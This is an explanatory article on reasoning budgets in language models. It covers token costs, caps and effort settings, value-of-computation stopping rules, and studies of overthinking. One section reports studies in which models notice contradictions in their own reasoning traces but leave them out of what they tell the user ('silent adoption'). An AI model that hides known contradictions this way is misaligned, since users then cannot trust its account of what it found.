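# How long an AI model should reason before answering, and whether it may leave known contradictions unresolved

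## What a reasoning model spends, and what a known contradiction is

A reasoning model is a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) that writes out intermediate working before it gives its final answer. Such models have become standard in commercial releases since OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched o1 in September 2024. The working often improves answers to problems with several steps, such as those in mathematics and programming. It also costs money and takes time, so the developer, the user or the model has to decide how much of it to produce. The working also tends to reveal problems in the material. For example, a model that adds up a column of figures may find that the total at the bottom is wrong. This raises the practical questions of how long a model should reason before it answers, and whether it may answer without resolving a contradiction it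 has found.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) advises against taking the word "reasoning" literally, because in this field it means only that the model outputs intermediate text that works through the task step by step.

### Tokens, traces and test-time compute

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often a word or part of one, and developers pay for each token they send or receive. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, puts a 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token.

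The reasoning trace is the text a model generates as working before its final answer. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands for a single request. Users rarely see all of it. OpenAI withholds the raw trace from developers, and Anthropic returns either a summary or no trace text, according to *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. Customers still pay for the full trace. In Anthropic's sample usage record, 312 of a reply's 348 output tokens are thinking.

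Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a request, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model's accuracy improved with more of either.

Suppose an employee gives a model an expense report and the company's travel policy, about 2,500 tokens together, and asks whether the hotel bill is within policy and how much the company should reimburse. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the trace counts as output. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the model's speed at 107 tokens a second at the default effort setting. The arithmetic for a 300-token answer is as follows.

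| Length of reasoning trace | Output tokens | Cost of the request | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $0.016 | 3 seconds |
| 3,000 tokens | 3,300 | $0.076 | 31 seconds |
| 30,000 tokens | 30,300 | $0.616 | 4 minutes 43 seconds |

The times leave out the wait before the first token, so real delays are somewhat longer. The shorter trace makes the request cost nearly five times as much and take eleven times as long. A company that handles a million such requests a month would pay $16,000 without a trace, $76,000 with the shorter one and $616,000 with the longer.

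The price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. Yet OpenAI estimates that Astra costs about 5% as much as Fable per task on one test of professional work, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI made the comparison itself, with Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one, but because the list prices are identical, most of the gap must come from the number of tokens used.

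A request can also take less time but cost more. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, and it processes requests in batches at half price for customers who can wait. With the same reasoning, the request with the 3,000-token trace would cost $0.152 and take as little as 12 seconds in fast mode, or cost $0.038 in a batch, with the answer arriving later.

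### One longer trace, or several attempts

A system can use extra compute on a request to produce one longer reasoning trace, in which each step builds on the earlier ones (sequential scaling), or to attempt the problem several times independently and choose among the results (parallel scaling). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to control the length of a single trace. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and, if needed, appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten it, the software inserts the end marker itself, which makes the model give its best current answer.

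Parallel attempts require a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is a majority vote on the final answers, and a more elaborate one uses a second model to score each attempt. OpenAI reported results for both methods with o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The model solved 74% of problems on average with one attempt each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. The last ten-point gain came from both making more attempts and choosing among them better.

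The method helps little on problems that the model rarely solves. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a thousand, 64 attempts give a chance of about 6%, and a majority vote would probably discard the lone correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that once the easy problems are solved, each additional success often takes exponentially more compute, so accuracy levels off under any practical budget.

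Running attempts in parallel saves time. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) counts both the total tokens generated, which track the cost, and sequential tokens, the length of the longest unbroken chain, which track the delay. Sixty-four attempts at the expense report, at 3,300 output tokens each, use 211,200 tokens and cost $4.22 in output charges, but if they run side by side the user waits only about half a minute. A single trace of the same total length would cost the same but take 33 minutes.

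Choosing among the attempts also takes compute. A method that compares every attempt with every other needs on the order of *N*² comparisons, or about 4,000 for 64 attempts. Published results do not always count this work. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) includes a survey of earlier studies, with a column showing whether each one counted judging in its compute budget.

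Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, bring all of these expenses under one definition. A system carries out a series of operations *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, such as generating a token, calling a checker or counting votes. Each has a cost *c*(*o*), and a reasoning budget *B* is the requirement that

Σ *c*(*oₜ*) ≤ *B*.

Their definition also covers search over prefixes, where a prefix is the part of a trace generated up to a given point. In this search, the software scores several unfinished traces, abandons the weak ones and extends the others, often with a vote or ranking at the end.

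### Caps, effort settings and deadlines

A hard token cap stops generation at a fixed count, whether or not the model has finished. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives nothing. A cap of 3,000 tokens would stop the request with the 3,000-token trace just before its answer began. OpenAI therefore advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Anthropic applies the cap to each request separately, so it does not limit the total number of tokens used by an agent, a model that calls software tools in a loop and makes a new request after each call.

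An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, guides how much work the model does without setting an exact amount. Anthropic calls it "soft guidance", and the model's outputs for two requests at the same setting can differ widely in length.

Under a wall-clock deadline, the software that sent the request waits until a set time and then continues without the model. The number of tokens this allows depends on the model's speed, which differs between models and varies with the load on the provider's machines. In thirty seconds, Claude Opus 5.5 can generate about 3,200 tokens and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 139 tokens a second, about 4,200. A system with a deadline also needs a preset fallback action for when the model's answer is late or invalid.

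Since 2024, control over reasoning length has largely passed from the developer to the model. Developers who wanted long reasoning at first had to choose a separate product, o1. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, followed about four months later with a published training recipe. In February 2025 Anthropic combined quick and extended answers in one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let developers cap the number of thinking tokens with a parameter documented in *Extended thinking* as `budget_tokens`. OpenAI's GPT-5, as *The Thinking Dial* recounts, arrived in mid-2025 with a router that sent each query to quick or deeper processing, and GPT-5.2 added five selectable levels that December. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, set its own depth of reasoning by default, and Anthropic began to replace the token budget with effort settings. According to Anthropic, developers do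 not set a thinking budget for its current models, which assess each request and may skip the reasoning trace entirely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, also adjusts its reasoning to the task, and it rejects requests to switch reasoning off.

### What counts as a contradiction

Claims are inconsistent when they cannot all be true, and instructions are inconsistent when no response could satisfy all of them. Each claim or instruction may look acceptable on its own.

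The employee's expense report is an example. It lists a flight at $620, three hotel nights at $480 in total and meals at $140. These add up to $1,240, but the stated total is $1,420. Assuming a total equals the sum of its items, the report can't be correct as written. Somebody may have swapped the 2 and the 4 when typing the total, or left out a taxi receipt for the missing $180, but the report doesn't show which.

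Here the contradiction is in the supplied facts. A supplied document can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) studies this case by giving models documents that contradict the answers they would otherwise give.

Instructions contradict each other when somebody asks for incompatible things. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) built such cases by assigning a model two opposing roles in one prompt, such as buyer and seller. The roles had equal authority and there was no rule for settling disputes, so nothing in the prompt determined which role to follow. Other instructions conflict only in some cases. For example, "reimburse the stated total" and "reimburse only itemised amounts" conflict when an expense report's stated total doesn't match the sum of its items.

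A model can also contradict itself, for example by calculating $1,240 early in the trace and writing $1,420 in the answer without having found any reason to change the figure. Rechecking its work may be enough to fix this, without outside information. Models can do this to some extent. Raschka notes that training that rewarded only the final result was enough to produce traces in which the model backtracks and corrects itself.

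### Noticing a contradiction and going on

Two models may both approve a total of $1,420 that doesn't match the items. One never compared them, and the other did and saw the mismatch. Better checking would help the first model, but the second needs a better policy for what to do when it finds a mismatch.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* calls these patterns silent adoption, in which the model follows the conflicting document without acknowledging any conflict, and flagged adoption, in which it acknowledges the conflict but follows the document anyway. The final answer is weak evidence of which occurred. Google's Gemini and the two open-weight models in the study acknowledged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in the justifications they gave the user.

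Lee and colleagues also asked their models directly whether the two roles were compatible. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of these responses, but declared it in only 22% of ordinary task answers. The gap makes it hard to explain their silence as simple inability. However, a correct reply to a direct question shows only that a model can recognise a conflict when someone points to it, not that it did so during the task. The five models were small or mid-sized, and another language model labelled the answers. Strictly, a known inconsistency is one that the model has shown it recognises, and a remark in the trace or the answer is better evidence of this than a reply to a direct question.

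A model in that position has several courses open to it.

| Response | What the model does | With the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Finds out which claim is wrong and corrects it | Checks the receipts, finds a typing error and changes the total to $1,240 |
| Containment | Leaves the contradiction in place but keeps it away from conclusions that do not depend on it | Checks the hotel rate of $160 a night against the policy and withholds a reimbursement figure |
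| Disclosure | Tells the user about the contradiction and how it handled it | States both figures and which one it used |
| Silent resolution | Acts on one side without telling the user | Approves $1,420 without comment |
| Refusal to answer | Gives no answer, or stops to ask | Asks the employee which figure is right |

A model can disclose a contradiction alongside any of the other responses except silent resolution. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions given to agents, therefore scores whether a reply names the conflict and, separately, which instruction it follows. Lee and colleagues also separate the two, and their labels include compromise. A model told to be both affirming and challenging can reasonably aim for something in between, but splitting the difference on the expense report gives $1,330, which is wrong whether the total has a typing error or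 the list lacks a receipt.

An agent may also fail to mention a conflict because of its output format. In 887 runs in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents settled a conflict between two sources by calling a tool, and in 876 of those runs the tool call was the entire output. A user who wants such an agent to disclose the conflict has to give it a place in the output to explain.

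### One budget for both

Finding and repairing a contradiction draws on the same limited budget as everything else the model does. Adding up three items takes a few dozen tokens. Finding out why they don't match the total may require opening receipts, and three receipts of 2,500 tokens each would add $0.03 in input charges alone, more than the whole request costs without a trace. In the inequality that Hariri and colleagues use, these checks count towards *B* along with every other operation. They also point out that a model working along a single trace can recover from an early mistake only by revising further along that trace, so the correction uses tokens that remained for the answer. Whether the repair is worth the tokens depends on how much it would improve the final decision. Under a hard cap, a search for the missing $180 could use up the whole allowance before the model reported that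 the hotel bill was within the policy, even though that conclusion doesn't depend on the total.

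## When another step of reasoning is worth its cost

Long before language models, computer scientists studied how to weigh a reasoning step's effect on the final decision against the time and computation it takes. Classical decision theory specifies which action an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences, but assumes that working out the choice takes no time or computation. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* dropped that assumption for software that has to support urgent decisions.

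Horvitz defined the net value of a computation as the value of the better information for the decision, minus what is lost in getting it, mostly through delay. His example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to start an expensive treatment for a patient with fast-changing breathing symptoms. The longer the system computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition. But the patient is gasping for breath, so a physician has specified in advance how quickly an answer loses value. Weighing the gain in precision against the loss from delay gives a net value that rises, peaks and then falls. The system should act at the peak, even though more computing would still improve the estimate.

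If the patient gets worse, delay does more harm and the best method may change. A cruder method that improves quickly at first can then work better than a more accurate one that starts slowly.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the trade-off a general form in 1991, which they called the value of computation. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more piece of reasoning, minus the cost of that reasoning. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for it, which can be rearranged slightly as

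VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ max E(*U*(*a*) | *b*′) ] − max E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) − cost(*c*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *b* is the agent's current belief state, including how likely it thinks each possible answer is to be right.
- *a* is an action the agent could take, such as giving a particular answer, and *U*(*a*) is how much that action turns out to be worth.
- max E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) is the expected worth of the best action on current beliefs.
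- *c* is a computation the agent could carry out next, and *b*′ is its belief state afterwards. The agent can't know *b*′ in advance, so the outer E averages over the possible results.
- cost(*c*) is the cost of the computation, in the same units as *U*.

An agent that acts now can expect a utility of max E(*U*(*a*) | *b*). If it carries out *c* first, it can expect the first term of the formula minus the cost of *c*. VOC is how much more it can expect from computing first than from acting now, so it should carry out the computation with the highest VOC if that value is positive, and otherwise act.

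Under this rule, a computation that could not change the agent's choice has no value, however much it might reveal. If the employee asks only about the hotel bill, the search for the missing $180 is an example. A later paper by Horvitz and colleagues, *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, makes the value of computation depend partly on the agent's best default action, meaning what it would do without further computation, so there is less to gain when the default is already good.

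### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A stopping rule is most useful when the computation has a usable answer ready whenever it stops. Horvitz objected that theorists usually treated partial solutions as worthless, though they often have some value. In 1988 Dean and Boddy introduced the term anytime algorithm for a procedure that returns the best answer found so far whenever a user interrupts it. For example, a route planner might find a passable route within a second and then keep looking for shorter ones. Researchers later distinguished these interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which need to know the available time in advance and only have to produce an answer by the end of it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems that combine several anytime algorithms.

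To decide when to interrupt such an algorithm, a system needs the algorithm's performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of computing time. Engineers can estimate the profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answer at regular intervals. The quality on any one problem may differ from the average, so a system may also need to check progress. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* presents a stopping method that accounts for this uncertainty and for the time the checks take.

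A reasoning trace works roughly like an interruptible algorithm when the software stops it by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, but not when a hard token cap cuts it off. A reasoning model's performance profile is its chance of answering correctly as a function of the number of reasoning tokens used. In practice, this curve is not always smooth and does not always rise.

### A worked example

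Suppose a right answer is worth $0.50 to a user and a wrong one is worth nothing. The model reasons in blocks of 2,000 tokens, which cost $0.02 each. Without reasoning, it has a 0.80 chance of being right. One block raises this to 0.86, and a second raises it to 0.87.

| Reasoning tokens | Chance of being right | Expected worth of the answer | Cost of reasoning | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
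| None | 0.80 | $0.400 | $0.00 | $0.400 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | $0.430 | $0.02 | $0.410 |
| 4,000 | 0.87 | $0.435 | $0.04 | $0.395 |

The first block adds 0.06 × $0.50 = $0.03 in expected value and costs $0.02, so its value of computation is $0.01 and the model should continue. The next block adds only 0.01 × $0.50 = $0.005 and also costs $0.02, so its value of computation is −$0.015 and the model should stop after 2,000 tokens. Using both blocks would leave the user $0.005 worse off than using neither, even though the answer would be more likely to be right.

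At these prices, a block has to raise the chance of a right answer by four percentage points to pay for itself. That threshold depends on how much a right answer is worth and on the price of tokens. The first block pays for itself when a right answer is worth more than about $0.33, and the second when it is worth more than $2. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, each block would cost $0.04, and the model should answer without reasoning.

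The rule depends on the gain from the next block, not on how hard the question is. A model with a 0.30 chance of being right should stop at once if more reasoning would not help, while a model at 0.80 should continue if it could still gain six points.

### Where one-step lookahead fails

The worked example calculated the value of each block as though the model could do no more reasoning after it. This method, called one-step lookahead, can fail when reasoning helps only after several blocks.

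Suppose one block leaves the chance of a right answer at 0.80 but two raise it to 0.95, perhaps because the model sets up equations in the first and solves them in the second. A model that looks only one block ahead values the first block at −$0.02, so it stops with a net value of $0.40. Running both blocks would add 0.15 × $0.50 = $0.075 at a cost of $0.04, which would raise the net value to $0.435.

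*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by defining the value of a computation as the improvement from carrying it out and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. By this definition, the first block is worth $0.035 because it makes the second one useful.

The same failure can occur when every step provides evidence. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes a choice between two options, A and B. A succeeds half the time. B succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent can simulate B as often as it likes, with a small penalty each time. After one simulated success, B looks better, with an expected success rate of 5/9. Another success would strengthen the case for B, and a failure would make the two options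 look equal, so the agent would lose nothing by staying with B. Since no single further result can improve its choice, an agent using one-step lookahead stops. But two failures in a row would make A the better option, so the best policy is to continue if the penalty is small enough.

Hay and colleagues proved that one-step lookahead can stop too early but never continues too long. Its decision to stop is certain to be right only if it would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to. One-step lookahead is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before, a simpler condition given by Callaway and colleagues. So in the worked example, stopping after 2,000 tokens is correct only if no later block brings a large improvement.

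Looking further ahead justifies only a limited amount of reasoning. Hay and colleagues also proved that the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the worked example, certainty would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 1, which is worth $0.10. At $0.02 a block, the best policy would use at most five blocks on average, though it might use more on a particular question.

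Callaway and colleagues tested how much the error matters with a simple prediction task, such as guessing whether a share price will rise or fall. The agent could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence before it guessed, with a penalty to its score for each one. Their method estimates the value of computation from two bounds, the gain from one more step and the gain from perfect information. Across the settings where the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, this method scored 20.3% better on average than one-step lookahead. When the penalty was high, the one-step estimate became accurate because further steps were no longer worth taking.

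One-step lookahead can still be useful as an approximation. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* calls the assumption behind it "untenable in general", but Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello made that assumption when choosing which moves to examine. It soundly beat a program that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions.

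### The cost of deciding how long to reason

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so the estimate has a cost. Suppose the model in the worked example spends $0.005 before each block to estimate whether the block is worth running. It makes one estimate before the first block and another before declining the second, for a total of $0.01, which is everything it gained by reasoning. An agent could try to avoid this by first working out whether the estimate is worth making, but that would take computation too, and so on without end.

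Horvitz saw this problem in 1987 and concluded that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent deciding how to reason. By his standard, a good system need only choose the best of its available strategies, taking the resources for this higher-level reasoning as given. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) analysed how to split resources between planning the reasoning and carrying it out.

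Another reply is that a system can do most of the computation in advance. Callaway and colleagues tuned their estimator on practice problems, so that during a real task it only had to evaluate a short formula. They also tested it on a simulated emergency in which a manager must choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado, with time to run only some of the relevant simulations. The method was still worth using after they accounted for the computation it required. People may do something similar. Callaway and colleagues cite evidence from cognitive science that people learn from experience which kinds of thinking tend to help.

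These replies end the regress by fixing a limit or a learned rule at some level, so nobody has shown the complete system to be optimal. A learned rule may work badly on problems unlike those used to train it. Preparation also costs money, but a developer can spread that cost over many requests. If training a stopping rule costs $10,000 and the model handles a million requests like the one in the worked example, the rule costs $0.01 per request, which again equals the whole gain. Over a hundred million requests, it costs $0.0001 per request.

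### Building the cost into training

De Sabbata and colleagues applied the value of computation to language models by training them on a reward that includes the cost of the trace. For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and a reasoning trace *z*, the reward is

*R* = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ · *l*(*z*).

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without the trace, and π(*y* | *z*, *x*) is the probability with the trace. The trace has *l*(*z*) tokens, and γ sets the penalty for each one. A trace therefore gets a high reward if it makes the correct answer much more likely with few tokens.

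In each round of training, the model wrote four traces for every question. The researchers kept those whose reward was above the average for that question and trained the original model on them. They ran five rounds, using questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

The tests used two small models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and compared the method with STaR, an earlier method that trains on traces of any length that reach the correct answer. Compared with STaR, the new reward cut the average trace from 223 tokens to 171 (23%) for the smaller model and from 215 to 146 (32%) for the larger. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1% for the smaller model and from 61.9% to 63.5% for the larger, but these gains are within the margins of error. Compared with untrained models that had worked examples in the prompt, traces were 35%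 and 42% shorter.

To test whether a model had learned when reasoning is worthwhile, and not just to write shorter traces, De Sabbata and colleagues compared its traces on easy questions, which it could answer without reasoning, with those on hard ones, which it could not. With the new reward, the smaller model's traces were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so the new reward shortened its traces overall without matching them any better to difficulty.

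The reward also differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, the reward is logarithmic and so measures proportional change. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.86 earns about as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.1075, though a user who pays for right answers would value the first change eight times as highly. Second, training compares each trace with other traces for the same question, whereas the stopping rule compares reasoning further with stopping. Training can therefore keep a trace that isn't worth the computation if the alternatives were worse.

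### Forecasting the gain during a trace

A system can also estimate the benefit of more reasoning as the model reasons, without changing the model. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) attached a small forecasting network to three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The network uses the model's internal activity as it processes the question *x* and the prefix *z* to predict the expected reward, ψ(*t*), if the model reasons for *t* more tokens and then answers. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ψ(*t*) is the predicted probability that the answer will be right.

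The forecaster makes predictions at intervals of 512 tokens, from 0 to 8,192. For each *t* it produces two numbers, α and β, which define a probability distribution over rewards between 0 and 1. The predicted reward is the mean, α / (α + β). To collect training data, Zabounidis and colleagues generated full traces on mathematics problems, cut them at regular intervals and recorded how often the model answered correctly from each point.

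The user sets a price per token, λ, in units of reward. If *R*best is the reward of the best answer so far, the system continues when, for some *t*,

ψ(*t*) · (1 − *R*best) − λ*t* > 0.

In the worked example, a block costs $0.02 and a right answer is worth $0.50, so λ would be 0.04 per 2,000 tokens, or 0.00002 per token. Because the system checks every value of *t* up to 8,192, it can find a gain that appears only after several blocks, which one-step lookahead would miss.

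The formula assumes that the system can discard a new answer if it is worse than the old one. This is reasonable when a program can check answers, but otherwise the formula can overstate the benefit of continuing. After the first block in the worked example, *R*best is 0.86 and ψ is 0.87 for the next block. The formula gives 0.87 × 0.14 − 0.04, or about 0.08, so the system continues. If it can't check the answers, the actual gain is one percentage point, at a cost equivalent to four. A user can compensate by setting a higher λ, but λ then no longer represents the true price of a token.

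For the 4-billion-parameter model, the forecaster used 26% less compute on average than fixed token limits at the same accuracy, and 21% less than DeepConf, which stops according to the model's confidence. With equal compute, its largest accuracy gain over fixed limits was about four percentage points for each of the three models. Zabounidis and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose among the models. This matched the accuracy of the largest model with 10% to 12% less compute and raised peak accuracy by 1.7 points.

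At a high λ, the system gave a smaller share of its tokens to the hardest problems. That fits the theory, since extra reasoning isn't worth the tokens when the model is unlikely to find the answer anyway. But if the forecaster underestimated the model, the system would give up on problems the model could have solved.

All these results come from four sets of mathematics problems, with small models and at most 8,192 thinking tokens per trace. The forecasts were least accurate early in a trace, when stopping would save the most. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the forecaster is sometimes overconfident, so the system continues reasoning when it doesn't help. They add that collecting the forecaster's training data takes substantial resources, which the reported savings leave out.

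## What longer reasoning does to accuracy

The stopping rule depends on how much the next block of reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer. Researchers have estimated this by giving models different token limits, cutting finished traces short and changing the effort setting. Accuracy usually rises fast and then levels off. It is less clear how often further reasoning makes answers worse.

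### The case for more computation, and early objections

Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) that extra test-time compute let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model sometimes solved. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the "Wait" method of lengthening a trace, which they called budget forcing. It raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

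In the same year, Gema and colleagues published *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One task was to count an apple and an orange when the question also included irrelevant probabilities. The Claude models of the time used the irrelevant details more when they reasoned longer. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy but not how often it does.

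*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs, and the reasoning traces became shorter near that point even though the models had tokens left. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test required models to list every move. A puzzle with *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, too many for the models to print. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models could solve very large river-crossing puzzles when a solution existed, but still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves. The dispute is mainly about how models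 perform on larger puzzles, and provides little evidence on whether a longer trace makes the answer to a given question worse.

### Accuracy at increasing budgets

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They used budget forcing to cut off the reasoning of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The main test was 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

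| Reasoning budget (tokens) | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Zhou and colleagues define marginal utility as the change in accuracy from 500 more tokens. For R1-32B, it averaged 3.2 points at lengths below 2,000 tokens, 0.9 points between 4,000 and 8,000, and was slightly negative above 12,000.

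A user who pays for tokens should often stop well before accuracy peaks. At the prices in the earlier worked example, each block of 2,000 tokens has to add four percentage points of accuracy to be worth its price. R1-32B gained 8.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens but only 3.7 over the next 2,000, so the best budget in the table is 4,000 tokens. If a right answer were worth $5 instead of $0.50, each block would have to add only 0.4 points, and the best budget would be 12,000 tokens.

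The evidence for a decline after the peak is weaker. R1-32B's accuracy fell 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which is about half a problem out of 60, and s1-32B's fell by about one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

The best budget also varied with difficulty. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for level 1 and 7,500 for level 5. A single budget gives too many tokens to the easy problems or too few to the hard ones. Li, Hou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Thinking*, set a separate budget for each question by predicting how consistently the model would answer it. This method used 20% to 60% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy.

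### Answers that flip

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If a longer reasoning budget corrects five wrong answers but makes five right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore tracked flip events, in which a model's answer changes between one budget and the next. A positive flip turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a negative flip does the reverse.

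They report that negative flips outnumber positive ones beyond about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B, but this crossover point is unreliable. It conflicts with their accuracy figures, which rise by two points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, so positive flips must have been more common over that range. Their counts also imply a net gain of 111 right answers from 1,000 tokens onwards, though the test has only 60 problems.

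The researchers read individual traces from 80 cases in which longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused. On one counting problem, the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but then suspected that it had counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198.

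Appending "Wait" might itself cause some of these reversals. To check, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 traces that passed 8,000 tokens without forcing. Accuracy also fell with length in these traces, from 52.1% for those of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But models tend to write more on harder problems, so this comparison can't show that the extra length caused the errors.

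### Testing every prefix of a trace

Comparing different points in the same trace avoids that problem, because the question stays the same. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this in four steps:

1. The model writes a full trace, which the software splits into steps at the line breaks.
2. The software takes every prefix, starting with an empty one, and appends a sentence that makes the model answer immediately.
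3. A second model extracts each answer, and the software compares it with the answer key.
4. The shortest prefix that gives the right answer marks how much reasoning the model needed.

Any reasoning after that point counts as overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues call it verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. Both kinds waste tokens, and harmful overthinking also deprives the user of a right answer.

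One study tested five models that work with images and text on six benchmarks. The models could often answer correctly before doing any reasoning. Stopping the reasoning at the first point where the model would answer correctly raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average and, according to the paper's summary, by up to 21%. The pattern was similar for two models tested on text alone.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | First correct prefix | Average steps, full trace | Average steps, first correct prefix |
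|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The full trace still beat no reasoning by a wide margin in all four cases, so the results don't support switching reasoning off.

The accuracy gain equals the rate of harmful overthinking because both measure the share of questions where some prefix of the reasoning gave the right answer and the full trace gave a wrong one. For Qwen3 on GPQA, both are 22.1 percentage points.

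To find out what went wrong, Caldarella and colleagues had another language model compare the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 harmful cases. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common category for any model on any benchmark. More often, the model misread the image or drew a conclusion that its reasoning did not support. In a question about a food web, one model first answered correctly that krill would decline if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, even though it reasoned that herring would increase.

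### Why cutting traces short did not help

Stopping early can lower accuracy overall, even if later reasoning can spoil a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that stops a trace once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. With a setting of five steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. With two steps, the average trace shrank to 5.1 and accuracy fell to 63.2%. The rule stops on stable wrong answers as well as right ones, so it also cuts off traces in which the model would have corrected itself.

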